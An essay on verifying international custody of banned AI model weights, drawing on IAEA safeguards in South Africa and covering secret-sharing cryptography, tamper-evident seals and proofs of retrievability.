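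Checking correctness was fairly routine, if laborious, because inspectors could measure the declared material and compare the results with the declaration. To check completeness, they had to reconstruct about fifteen years of production, as the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product rich in uranium-235 and a depleted remainder. As much uranium-235 must come out as goes in, so a shortfall in the accounts could mean the operator has hidden some of the product. The inspectors calculated this balance for two plants and found apparent discrepancies at both.

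The discrepancies may have arisen innocently, because the operators considered depleted uranium almost worthless and had not measured it carefully. The inspectors therefore checked other records, including the plants' operating logs and the older plant's electricity consumption since 1980, and found them consistent with the declared production. The inspectors were lucky that these records still existed, because the agreement required the operators to keep records for only five years.

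In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Its team had visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, after receiving information about the site. South African officials told the team that a large metal building there was a store and workshop. It took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing.

Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. The inspectors had spent months examining the country's nuclear industry, but their 1992 report did not mention a weapons programme. South Africa had dug two shafts for underground tests at Vastrap in the 1970s. The report's findings were not exactly wrong, because the weapons uranium was in the declared inventory and South Africa had abandoned the test site before it finished its first device.

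After the announcement, the IAEA brought in weapons experts, who interviewed the programme's leading staff, visited its workshops and audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium. Further work on thousands of operating records greatly reduced the discrepancy at the older plant. But the government had destroyed most of the remaining secret documents in the week before the announcement, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme used. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) therefore reported only that the findings were "consistent with" the declared scope of the programme and that the team had found "no indication" that usable sensitive components remained.

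The IAEA took much longer to reach a general conclusion about the whole country. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, South Africa first appeared in the 2010 list of states where the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. That was 19 years after its first declaration, and its government had cooperated for most of that time.

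A custodian of weights could verify correctness better than the IAEA can. Uranium measurements have margins of error, whereas a hash shows whether two files are identical, and the decoy tests could eventually tie a file to the model that customers used. Completeness would be much harder to verify. South Africa's plant could have made only a limited amount of weapons uranium from the material and electricity it consumed, so inspectors could calculate the most that might be missing. Copying a file uses up nothing that inspectors could measure, so neither sealing an authenticated copy nor deleting it would show whether other copies are hidden.

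### Evidence of hidden copies

An incomplete declaration may omit a whole model or a copy of a declared one. A depositor is more likely to be caught omitting a model, because training uses an enormous amount of computation. Inspectors could add up the chip time in a company's data centres, subtract the work the company can account for and ask about the remainder. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for the H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for about twelve days, which would leave a noticeable gap in the records.

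This kind of accounting has a problem similar to that of the badly measured depleted uranium. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times the limit on new training in the MIRI drafts. Inspectors would have to establish whether the extra computation was repetition or was used to train a second, secret model.

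Chip accounting does not help find an extra copy of a declared model, because copying takes minutes and hardly uses the chips. Logs are more useful, because storage systems can record who opened a file and when, and network equipment can record large transfers. A treaty could require companies to preserve these logs from the day of signature and to deposit hashes of them, so that nobody could alter them later without detection. But a company could have edited its logs from before signature before anyone asked for them. Logs are therefore better at exposing a careless omission, such as a forgotten backup, than a deliberate one.

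People may know things that the logs don't record. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, and states could use them without waiting for new technology. Whether they work depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and, in interviews, how well they lie. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, a report is almost certain within the year, but if only five know, the chance is about 10 per cent. A secret training project might need hundreds of staff, but one engineer with access could copy the weights, and a government could keep the copy with the help of a few others.

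Interviews were valuable in South Africa because the government had decided to disclose the programme and its staff were free to talk. A government hiding a copy could choose who met the inspectors and threaten anyone who might speak. A treaty could give inspectors the right to choose which staff to interview and to take them abroad with their families for the interviews, but the inspectors would still have to pick one of the few people who knew about the copy.

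Foreign intelligence services might intercept a message about a hidden copy or recruit someone who knows where it is. Finding the copy can still be difficult after a tip. The inspectors who visited Vastrap were at the right place and still did not report a test site. A tip about weights might concern a drive that someone could move before inspectors arrived. Baker and colleagues add that other countries find it hard to check intelligence claims, so an accusation based on secret sources may persuade only the accuser's allies.

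If inspectors find a suspicious file, the deposited model could help identify it. A fine-tuned copy usually has weights close to those of the original, so comparing the weights can reveal the relationship even when the hashes differ. An owner could disguise the copy by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the file without changing the model's answers. Inspectors could then compare the answers instead, but unless they had recorded a large set of reference answers before sealing the deposit, they would have to open the store for every comparison. A state that chose deletion could keep the same set of answers, though not the weights.

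A hidden copy may also be discovered when its owner uses it. Monitoring AI chips could reveal large-scale use, and Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. An unused copy occupies no chips, and a few copies running on a small cluster would fall far below that scale. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders might notice a powerful model in wide commercial or military use from its effects. They expect two other important uses, cyber operations and developing more AI, to be difficult to detect.

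## Encrypting the weights and dividing the key

After inspectors authenticate a deposit, the parties encrypt it so that a thief or the host state would find only ciphertext in the store. They then divide the key among several shareholders. With small numbers, the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand. It is harder to decide how many shareholders must agree and to keep their shares safe for as long as the ban lasts.

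### One short key for terabytes of weights

The parties could encrypt the weights with AES-256, a version of the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit (32-byte) key. An ordinary server encrypts at least a gigabyte per second, so a 2-terabyte model would take about half an hour. Anyone with both the encrypted weights and the key can recover the model.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, pointed out that encrypting the key only creates another key to protect. A single copy of the key can be lost through a computer failure, a sudden death or sabotage, while every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. He proposed dividing the key so that a set number of shareholders can recover it together and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

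Cutting the key into five pieces would not achieve this. The parties would need all five pieces to open the store, and a thief with four would have only about 51 bits left to guess, which is easy for a government's computers. Physical locks would be impractical. Shamir cites a textbook problem in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. They would need 462 locks, and each would carry 252 keys.

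The parties could divide the weights instead of the key, but each share would then have to be as large as the model. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) explains that if a group one share short of the threshold knows nothing about the secret, the last share has to supply as much information as the whole secret contains. Five shares of a 2-terabyte model would take up 10 terabytes and need five sealed stores, whereas five shares of its key would take up about 160 bytes.

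### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To let any two of three shareholders recover a secret, a dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each shareholder one point on the line. The dealer does all the arithmetic modulo a prime number, dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder.

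Suppose the secret is 12 and the prime is 31. The dealer picks a random slope, say 7, which gives the line f(x) = 12 + 7x. The shares are:

- f(1) = 19
- f(2) = 26
- f(3) = 33, which becomes 2 after subtracting 31

The first and third shareholders can recover the secret from their shares, 19 and 2. The difference is 2 − 19 = −17, or 14 modulo 31. Their points are two steps apart, so the line rises by 14 / 2 = 7 per step. The secret is one step back from the first share, at 19 − 7 = 12.

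The first shareholder knows only that the line passes through 19 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 19. If it were 1, the slope would be 18, and so on. Each of the 31 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to have picked any slope, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. With ordinary arithmetic, it might, because a shareholder who knew that the slope was positive, for example, could rule out every secret above 19.

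For a threshold of three, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves. To divide a real AES key as a single number, the dealer would use a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶. The slope and any other coefficients must be truly random. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends*, on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's website Schneier on Security, warns that the scheme is only as good as its random number generator. In the example, a shareholder who guessed the slope of 7 could subtract it from 19 to get the secret.

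### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold protects better against theft but makes permanent loss of the key more likely. Suppose thieves steal each of five shares with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that they get the three or more shares needed to rebuild a 3-of-5 key is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856. For a 5-of-5 key they need all five, and the probability falls to 0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

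Suppose instead that each shareholder loses its share with probability 0.1. A 3-of-5 key becomes unrecoverable if three or more shareholders lose their shares, which again has a probability of 0.00856. A 5-of-5 key becomes unrecoverable if even one does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

| Threshold | Probability that thieves can rebuild the key | Probability that nobody can recover it |
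|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 0.08146 | 0.00046 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00856 | 0.00856 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00046 | 0.08146 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.40951 |

Shamir favoured the balance in the 3-of-5 row, where the key can still be recovered if any two shares are lost and stays secret if any two are stolen. For banned weights, however, a thief who obtained both the key and the ciphertext would have the model, whereas losing the key would only have the same effect as deleting the deposit. States that mainly fear the model might therefore prefer 4-of-5, and a depositor that hopes to get it back might prefer 3-of-5. Refusing to provide a share has the same effect as losing it, so under a 4-of-5 rule any two shareholders can prevent the weights from being decrypted.

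The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, had to annul its 2025 election because a trustee permanently lost his part of the decryption key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The IACR had divided the key among three trustees and required all three to take part in decrypting the result. For the repeat election it required only two of the three, although the original rule had been designed to prevent any two trustees from decrypting votes together.

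The figures in the table assume that each theft or loss is independent, which is doubtful when the shareholders are allies. Allied states exchange intelligence and buy similar equipment, so one spy or software flaw might expose several shares. They may also hand over shares willingly. If three of the five shareholders always lose their shares to thieves together, with probability 0.1, the probability that thieves can rebuild a 3-of-5 key rises from 0.00856 to 0.1.

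Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine founding states each hold part of the encrypted weights, and that decrypting them require the consent of two-thirds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. Five of the nine states are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information.

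If thieves stole each of the nine shares independently with probability 0.1, the probability of their getting the six they need would be about 0.00006. If the five allies' shares were always stolen together, the thieves would need only one more, and the probability would be about 0.034, more than 500 times as high. Forethought wants to stop the United States from taking control of the project. But the United States could decrypt the weights if its four intelligence partners and one other founding state gave it their shares.

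### Requiring the consent of two rivals and the custodian

A simple threshold counts shares regardless of who holds them. A treaty between rivals may need to require both sides' consent, however many other shareholders agree. Simmons, who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, gave an example in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990). Under his hypothetical treaty, an action needs the agreement of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American one.

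The United States, China and the custodian could build such a rule in two layers. They would first divide the key into three numbers that add up to it, so that recovering the key requires all three. In the example modulo 31, the American number might be 20, the Chinese number 5 and the custodian's 18. These add up to 43, and subtracting 31 gives the key, 12. Each party would then use Shamir's scheme to divide its own number, for example 2-of-3 among American officials, 2-of-3 among Chinese officials and 3-of-5 among the custodian's senior staff.

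With the same probability of 0.1 for each share, thieves could rebuild either country's number with probability 0.028 and the custodian's with probability 0.00856. They would need all three numbers, so their chance of obtaining the key is about 0.000007. The probability of losing the key by accident is about 6 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if each party kept its number in one piece. The nested rule is therefore slightly safer against theft than a 5-of-5 key and much safer against accidents. However, either government can still block every opening. Each government also controls its own officials, so their shares can be treated as independent only when the threat is an outsider or an accident.

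### Creating the key and checking the shares

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows the secret and could keep a copy. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991) noted that in international applications there is usually nobody whom all the parties trust to be the dealer. They described a bank vault whose two controllers each secretly enter a random number while setting up the lock. The lock adds the numbers digit by digit, without carrying, and uses the result as its combination, which neither controller knows. They extended this method to any number of parties, each of which can then divide its own contribution among others that it trusts to act on its behalf.

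Cryptographers call such methods distributed key generation. Suppose three parties, A, B and C, want a 2-of-3 key modulo 31. Each secretly picks a random line and sends every party, including itself, the line's value at that party's position.

| | Secret line | Sent to A (x = 1) | Sent to B (x = 2) | Sent to C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 9 + x | 10 | 11 | 12 |
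| C | 30 + 4x | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Sum modulo 31 | 12 + 7x | 19 | 26 | 2 |

Each party adds the three values it has received. The sums are the same shares as before, so the secret is again 12, but nobody has seen it. If at least one party chose its line at random and kept it private, the others could not have predicted or steered the result.

However, the machine that encrypts the weights needs a complete key. The parties can address this with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the matching private key decrypts. They would jointly generate a key pair whose private key exists only as shares. A machine in the sealed room would choose a random AES key for the file, encrypt the weights with it, and encrypt this file key with the public key. Inspectors would then destroy the machine, but a depositor who had secretly controlled it could still know the file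 key. This would be especially dangerous if the depositor were also the host state, because the ciphertext would be on its territory.

A shareholder can also cheat by submitting a false share when the parties recover the key. Suppose the third shareholder submits 5 instead of 2. Combined with the first share, 19, this gives the wrong secret, 26. But the third shareholder has now seen the 19 and can work out the real secret, 12, alone by combining it with the true share, 2.

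Verifiable secret sharing prevents this by having the dealer publish values that anyone can use to check a share. In the cryptographer Paul Feldman's method, the dealer in the example would publish g¹² and g⁷, where g is a public number in a system whose exponents wrap round at 31. With realistically large numbers, today's computers could not work out 12 from g¹². The third shareholder's share of 2 passes because g² equals g¹² × (g⁷)³, whose exponents add up to 33, or 2 modulo 31. A false share of 5 would fail. CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography I*, a security company's explainer, describes a further check in which the shareholders compare the published values they received, in case the dealer sent different ones to different people.

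Some schemes can recover the right secret even when a few shares are false. Simmons describes one by Robert McEliece and Dilip Sarwate that needs two extra shares for each false one. A 3-of-5 key could therefore be recovered despite one false share if all five shareholders took part. The participants would know that somebody had cheated but not necessarily who.

### Renewing shares over decades

If a ban lasts for decades, thieves can collect shares one at a time. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of stealing any given share in a year. Over 30 years, they would have about an 11 per cent chance of obtaining at least three of five. If the shareholders replaced all the shares every year, so that old ones would not work with new ones, the thieves would need to steal three in the same year. The 30-year probability would fall to about 0.03 per cent.

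The shareholders can change their shares without changing the key or re-encrypting the weights. They add a random line that equals zero at x = 0, so the secret stays the same. In the example, adding 5x turns 12 + 7x into 12 + 12x, and the shares change from 19, 26 and 2 to 24, 5 and 17. A thief who combined the first old share, 19, with the third new one, 17, would get 20 instead of the real secret, 12. Shamir already suggested changing the shares in this way, and *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* credits Amir Herzberg and three colleagues with a full method.

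In practice, each shareholder contributes its own random line. *Pivot* (2026), a design for a long-running service that depends on a divided master key, needs only one honest contribution to make the new shares unpredictable. The shareholders also update the published values used to check the shares and must agree on which set is current. Regular renewal would also reveal a lost share while the other shareholders could still replace it.

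The shareholders can change the membership and the threshold at the same time, for example when a state joins or leaves the treaty. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) describes how each member of the old group divides its share among the members of the new group, who combine the pieces they receive into new shares.

Renewal works only if shareholders erase their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have. Three shareholders who secretly keep their shares from the same year can rebuild a 3-of-5 key decades later, even if other shareholders have since replaced them. Renewal therefore protects much better against outside thieves than against dishonest shareholders. If the parties suspected such a group, they could open the store and encrypt the weights with a new key, but this would help only if nobody had copied the old ciphertext.

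### Decrypting without rebuilding the private key

If shareholders combine their shares on one machine, that machine will briefly hold the whole private key, and someone could copy it. Threshold decryption avoids this because each shareholder uses its share in a separate calculation and sends only the result.

Suppose the private key is 12 and the public key is g¹². To encrypt the file key, the machine in the sealed room chose a random number r, stored c = gʳ and masked the file key with (g¹²)ʳ, which equals c¹². The parties need c¹² to remove the mask. The first and third shareholders take c from the store and return c¹⁹ and c². Anyone can then compute (c¹⁹)¹⁷ × (c²)¹⁵ = c³⁵³, which equals c¹² because 353 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 31. The exponents 17 and 15 depend only on which shareholders take part. Nobody learns the private key or another shareholder's share.

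Threshold decryption still reveals the file key, and the machine that decrypts the weights then holds them unencrypted, so it doesn't make an opening safe. But the private key stays divided, so the parties can use the same shares to protect several models and to reseal an opened one with a new file key. They could also perform the AES decryption jointly, so that not even the file key would exist in one place. This would probably be far too slow, because AES works on blocks of 16 bytes and a 2-terabyte file has 125 billion of them.

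These methods do not yet have a common American standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs for public analysis, including designs for joint AES, decryption and key generation. Each submission must include a proof of security against participants who actively cheat, but it need only discuss how shareholders could recover from attackers who compromise one participant after another over time. By autumn 2026, NIST had listed 60 preliminary entries but had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. A custodian could already use Shamir's basic scheme, but for threshold decryption it would have to choose a design that NIST had not finished examining.

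### What quantum computers threaten

A large quantum computer would break some parts of this system but not others. Shamir's shares are safe because a group below the threshold has too little information to work out the secret, however much computing power it has. AES-256 also looks safe. Brandão and Peralta place it in the highest of NIST's five categories of resistance to quantum attack, and the best known quantum method would still need around 2¹²⁸ steps.

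Older forms of public-key encryption are the weak parts, because they rely on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An eavesdropper could record a share sent under such encryption today and read it decades later. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable standards for public-key encryption and digital signatures by 2035, and has already published replacements. Signatures are less urgent, because the parties can switch methods before anyone can forge them, whereas they cannot protect a message that has already been recorded. The safest course would be to deliver the first shares by hand and use quantum-resistant encryption for every later renewal.

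Feldman's check is also vulnerable, because a quantum computer could calculate 12 from the published value g¹² without any shares. The threshold decryption in the example has the same weakness, because its public key is g¹². The parties would need quantum-resistant versions of both. The early entries on NIST's list include several quantum-resistant versions of threshold decryption, based on a different kind of mathematics.

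Mathematicians could find a weakness in AES itself. The parties could guard against this by dividing the weights as well as, or instead of, the key. *PROPYLA* (2017) and *ELSA* (2018), two designs for long-term data storage, use secret sharing in this way. For a 2-terabyte model with five shareholders, each renewal could involve sending up to 40 terabytes, since every shareholder would send 2 terabytes to each of the other four. Sending that much data would cost little compared with training the model, so the main cost would be sealing and inspecting five stores instead of one.

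### Copies that were never encrypted

Encryption does not affect a hidden copy made before the deposit. A government with such a copy would lose nothing if the deposited weights became unrecoverable, and would have a reason to make them so, because it would then have the only working copy. Under the nested rule, it could do this by destroying two of its three shares. It could then tell the other parties that its officials had lost the shares by accident, as happened with the IACR's trustee.

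## Sealing and inspecting the storage hardware

The encrypted weights may have to stay in storage for decades, and the parties need a way to tell whether anyone has opened the store between inspections. The IAEA has the same problem with plutonium. Its inspectors measure the material, seal the container, leave cameras running and return at set intervals. If they find a gap in the record, they measure the material again. A custodian could adopt most of this routine, but measuring again would help much less, because copying a file does not change it.

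### How the IAEA watches stored plutonium

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so inspectors can often measure it with instruments outside the container. When they need more precise results, they send small samples to a laboratory. In 2023 the IAEA used 1,056 non-destructive measuring systems and collected 565 samples. Measuring takes time and can expose staff to radiation, so inspectors seal the container afterwards. If they later find the seal and container undamaged, they can rely on the original measurement.

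How often inspectors visit depends partly on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA plans around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, which would fill less than half a litre as solid metal. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to make finished metal weapon parts from diverted material, assuming it had already built and tested the necessary facilities. This conversion time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium compounds such as the oxide, and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel.

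The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of nuclear material in roughly the time it takes to convert the material for use in a weapon. The interval may be longer in states where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. The standard goal is one month for unirradiated direct-use material, which is plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a state could put into a weapon without enriching it further or separating it from used fuel. The IAEA (2026) reports that it reminded Iran of the agency's timeliness goal in July 2025, when inspections there had stopped.

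A state needs 7 to 10 days to make plutonium metal into weapon parts, so inspectors who visit monthly might find a container empty after the parts were finished. Unencrypted weights would take almost no time to convert. A thief with suitable chips could run the model on the day of the theft, and even weekly inspections would come too late to prevent that.

The IAEA does this work on a large scale. In 2023 it verified about 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, compared with 25,600 and 1,414 in 2022. Its regular safeguards budget that year was €162 million, which covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations. A custodian with a few dozen models in one or two buildings would need only a small fraction of this equipment, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

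### How seals reveal an opening

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a handbook from about 2011, says a sealing system consists of a container, a wire or cable that holds it shut, and a seal that joins the ends of the wire. Inspectors have to examine all three, because an undamaged seal proves little if someone has cut a hole in the back of the container. Seals are meant to show that someone has opened the container. They provide no physical protection, and a person with wire cutters can get past most of them in seconds.

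The best-known type is a metal seal no larger than a coin, which the IAEA has used since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect* describes how an inspector threads a wire through the container's closure, brings the ends together in the base of the seal and snaps on a copper cap. The inner surfaces carry unique markings, including random scratches and smears of solder, which a substitute seal would have to reproduce to go undetected. The IAEA photographs these markings before installation. To check the seal, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal and wire back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the photographs.

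A fibre-optic seal called COBRA replaces the wire with a bundle of plastic fibres, whose ends form a random pattern inside the seal. The inspector shines light into the loop, photographs the pattern of bright dots, and compares the photograph with one taken at installation. If someone has cut and rejoined the loop, the pattern will be different. Inspectors can check the seal on the spot without removing it.

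Electronic seals also use a loop of optical fibre, but they monitor it continuously. In the EOSS model, a laser sends a pulse round the loop about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the seal records the date, the time and how long it stayed open. According to the IAEA handbook, nobody knew of a way to splice the fibre between two pulses. Switches and a foil of fine wires protect the electronics, and if someone opens or drills into the housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys it uses to authenticate its messages. An intruder could install a new seal but could not make it authenticate messages as the old one did. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, powers this erasure even if the main batteries fail.

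The IAEA is replacing both the metal seal and EOSS (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the new passive seal has an aluminium and polycarbonate body with a unique etched pattern, and inspectors can check it on site. Eight facilities in four states were using the new electronic seal by mid-2025. A custodian of model weights would also have to change seal designs from time to time, because the longer a design stays in service, the more time a government has to buy or steal examples and practise opening them.

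A custodian of model weights would have more use for an electronic seal, which logs how long a container was open, than for a metal seal, which shows only that someone has opened it since the last check. The length of the opening is important evidence because copying a large file takes time. It usually matters little for plutonium, since inspectors can measure the contents again. A passive seal would serve as a backup in case the electronics failed.

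### Cameras, walls and remote monitoring

Cameras record who came near the container and what they did. The IAEA's modern cameras have a sealed core that protects the image sensor and electronics, and they can take a picture every second. They authenticate their images cryptographically, so a host cannot replace a picture of an intruder with one of an empty room. According to the IAEA handbook, several inspectorates can use the same camera without extra security measures. The custodian and rival governments could all receive the same authenticated images of a weight store.

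Cameras need light, and a power cut can make the record inconclusive, so the IAEA developed battery-powered backup lamps. Reviewing thousands of pictures is tedious, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software to help with this at seven facilities in Canada. Pictures of a weight store should be easier to review than those of a working nuclear plant, because nobody would have a reason to enter the store between inspections.

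A thief could avoid the door, its seal and the cameras pointed at it by coming through a wall or floor. Two IAEA laser systems could help detect this. One scans a container's surface so that inspectors can check it for changes, and they used it on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024. The other, called a laser curtain, detects anything that enters a marked-off area. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states, as an efficient alternative to sealing every cask separately.

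Much of this equipment can send data to headquarters without an inspector's visit. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities remotely. The equipment helped it maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war restricted inspectors' access to some sites. Remote monitoring would be even more valuable for weights, because it could reveal within minutes that someone had opened the storage hardware. However, the host state controls the power supply and the telephone lines, so the treaty would have to specify how long the signal could be down before the other parties had the right to send inspectors.

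### Building a store for weights

The store could be as simple as a few drives containing ciphertext, locked in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals and has no network connection. The drives would have power only during inspections, so nobody could read them remotely. Cameras and electronic seals need a connection to send their reports, which the parties would run through separate wiring outside the enclosure.

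The choice of drive would matter over decades. Flash memory stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away when the drive has no power. Hard disks and magnetic tape generally keep data longer, but the parties would still have to copy the ciphertext to new equipment periodically. They would also want at least two copies, because any drive can fail, and they would have to guard each one.

Both sides would need to inspect the hardware before loading anything. A host state could hide a transmitter in a drive, or a second memory chip that keeps data after inspectors believe they have erased it. Suppose the parties buy 100 drives, take 20 apart at random and use 4 of the rest, and that taking a drive apart always reveals tampering. A saboteur who could rig drives before the selection would do best to rig four, which would give about an 8 per cent chance that at least one rigged drive was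 used and none was taken apart. If the parties took 60 apart instead, the best strategy would be to rig one drive, with a 4 per cent chance of success. Drives are cheap, so the parties could lower the risk further by buying a thousand.

A rigged drive in the store would receive only ciphertext. The machine that encrypts the weights is more dangerous because it handles them unencrypted, so the parties should examine it more thoroughly than anything else in the building.

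The enclosure should also detect attempts to break in. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture. Scher and Thiergart discuss an enclosure that destroys an AI chip if it detects tampering. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test, in less than two years, one version of the monitoring device that this enclosure protects. Both reports deal with computers in use, which need cooling and fast cables. Drives that are switched off need neither, so their enclosure has fewer openings to protect.

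The parties could protect the data with a self-erasing key like those in the electronic seal. Before loading the drives, they would encrypt the ciphertext a second time, with an outer key stored only in a small battery-powered memory inside the enclosure. If someone broke in, the memory would erase this key, and even the shareholders could not decrypt the stolen data.

However, a false alarm or a dead battery would destroy the deposit. The parties could divide a backup of the outer key among the shareholders, but a thief who stole enough shares of both keys could then read the weights. As with the choice of threshold, the parties would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of loss.

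The custodian and a rival of the host state could each attach their own seal. If each seal had a 10 per cent chance of missing an opening, and the two failed independently, both would miss it 1 per cent of the time. Two seals of the same design would probably have the same flaws, so the parties should choose different designs and keep the details from each other. The IAEA combines independent devices in this way and recently approved such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

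If a host state worried that a rival's seal contained a microphone, the rival could bring several identical seals and let the host choose one for the enclosure and take the others apart. Using both the rival's seal and the custodian's would give the host some protection against false accusations. If the rival's inspectors secretly damaged their own seal during a visit, the custodian's seal and the camera images would show that the enclosure had stayed closed.

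### Checking the file without reading it

Even if the seals are intact, the data may no longer be readable, because drives decay and a host state might have found a way to replace them. To check, inspectors could have a computer in the enclosure calculate the hash of the whole ciphertext, then compare it with the hash they recorded when they sealed the store. This takes about half an hour for a 2-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second. But the correct hash is the same every time, so a rigged computer could save it and return it even after the file was lost.

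A proof of retrievability solves this by changing the question each time. Before sealing the store, the inspectors use a secret key to calculate a tag for every block of the file and store the tags with the blocks. Later they ask for a random combination of blocks and tags, which the computer can supply only if it still has those blocks and tags. The answer is short even when the file is large.

Suppose the ciphertext consists of three blocks, 5, 9 and 20, and all arithmetic is again modulo 31. The inspectors secretly choose the factor 3 and a secret offset for each block, 4, 11 and 7. They multiply each block by the factor and add its offset:

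- 3 × 5 + 4 = 19
- 3 × 9 + 11 = 38, which becomes 7
- 3 × 20 + 7 = 67, which becomes 5

The tags are therefore 19, 7 and 5. At the next inspection, the inspectors send three random numbers, say 2, 1 and 6. The computer multiplies each block by the corresponding number and adds the results, then does the same with the tags:

- Blocks: 2 × 5 + 1 × 9 + 6 × 20 = 139, which becomes 15
- Tags: 2 × 19 + 1 × 7 + 6 × 5 = 75, which becomes 13

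The inspectors can check this answer without the file. They multiply 15 by their secret factor, which gives 45, and add the offsets combined in the same way, 2 × 4 + 1 × 11 + 6 × 7 = 61. The total is 106, which leaves a remainder of 13, the same as the second number.

If the second block had changed from 9 to 10, the computer would return 16 and 13. The inspectors would calculate 3 × 16 + 61 = 109, which leaves 16 instead of 13, so they would detect the damage. A computer that didn't know the secret factor and offsets could only guess the right tag, and with realistically large numbers it would almost certainly guess wrong. The inspectors can generate all the offsets from one short key, so they have little to store, but they must keep this key from the host.

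Inspectors can save time by asking about a random sample of blocks. If 1 per cent of the blocks are damaged, the probability that a sample of 460 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99 per cent. The sample would usually miss a single damaged block among millions, so the parties would add enough error-correcting data before sealing the store to rebuild the file even if 1 per cent of it were lost. They could then repair any damage too small for the sample to detect reliably.

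Supporters of preserving retired AI models proposed a similar check in 2026. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders could not tell whether it was doing so. Under the proposal, a developer would register a fingerprint of the weights file when it archived a model, then regularly publish a short proof that it still held the matching file. Anyone could check the proof, which would reveal nothing about the weights. The supporters estimated that storing a model for thirty years, with spare copies, would cost about $10,000, well under 0.1 per cent of the cost of training it.

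A developer could cheat by registering a file full of zeros and keeping that, so the proposal requires an outside auditor to confirm that the fingerprint comes from a real model. In a custody arrangement, inspectors would already have done this when they accepted the deposit. The proposal also spares the developer from making another copy for someone else to hold. But it was designed for an owner who might delete a model that others want preserved. Under a ban, the other states mainly fear that the owner will keep using the model, and a proof that the file exists would not prevent that.

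The inspectors would enter their questions into the computer in the store themselves, because a host that could relay the questions elsewhere might remove the drives and answer from another building. The answers would also be an impractical way to smuggle out the ciphertext. A rigged computer that hid 64 bytes of it in an answer every month would take more than two billion years to send 2 terabytes.

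### Why an unnoticed opening matters

A proof of retrievability can show that every bit of the ciphertext is still in the store, but it can't show whether anyone has copied the drives. This is the main difference between storing weights and storing plutonium, which can't be stolen without leaving less of it in the store.

| | Plutonium | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 8 kilograms for a significant quantity | None of their own; 2 terabytes fit on a drive weighing a few grams |
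| Radiation signature | Gamma rays and neutrons, which detectors at an exit can pick up | None |
| Possibility of copying | None; a state has to produce more | Exact copies, which leave the original unchanged |
| Effect of a brief undetected opening | Little lasting harm if all the material is still there | Someone may have a permanent copy of the ciphertext |
| Value of re-measurement | Shows whether any material is missing and restores confidence in the store | Shows whether the file is intact, but not whether anyone has copied it |

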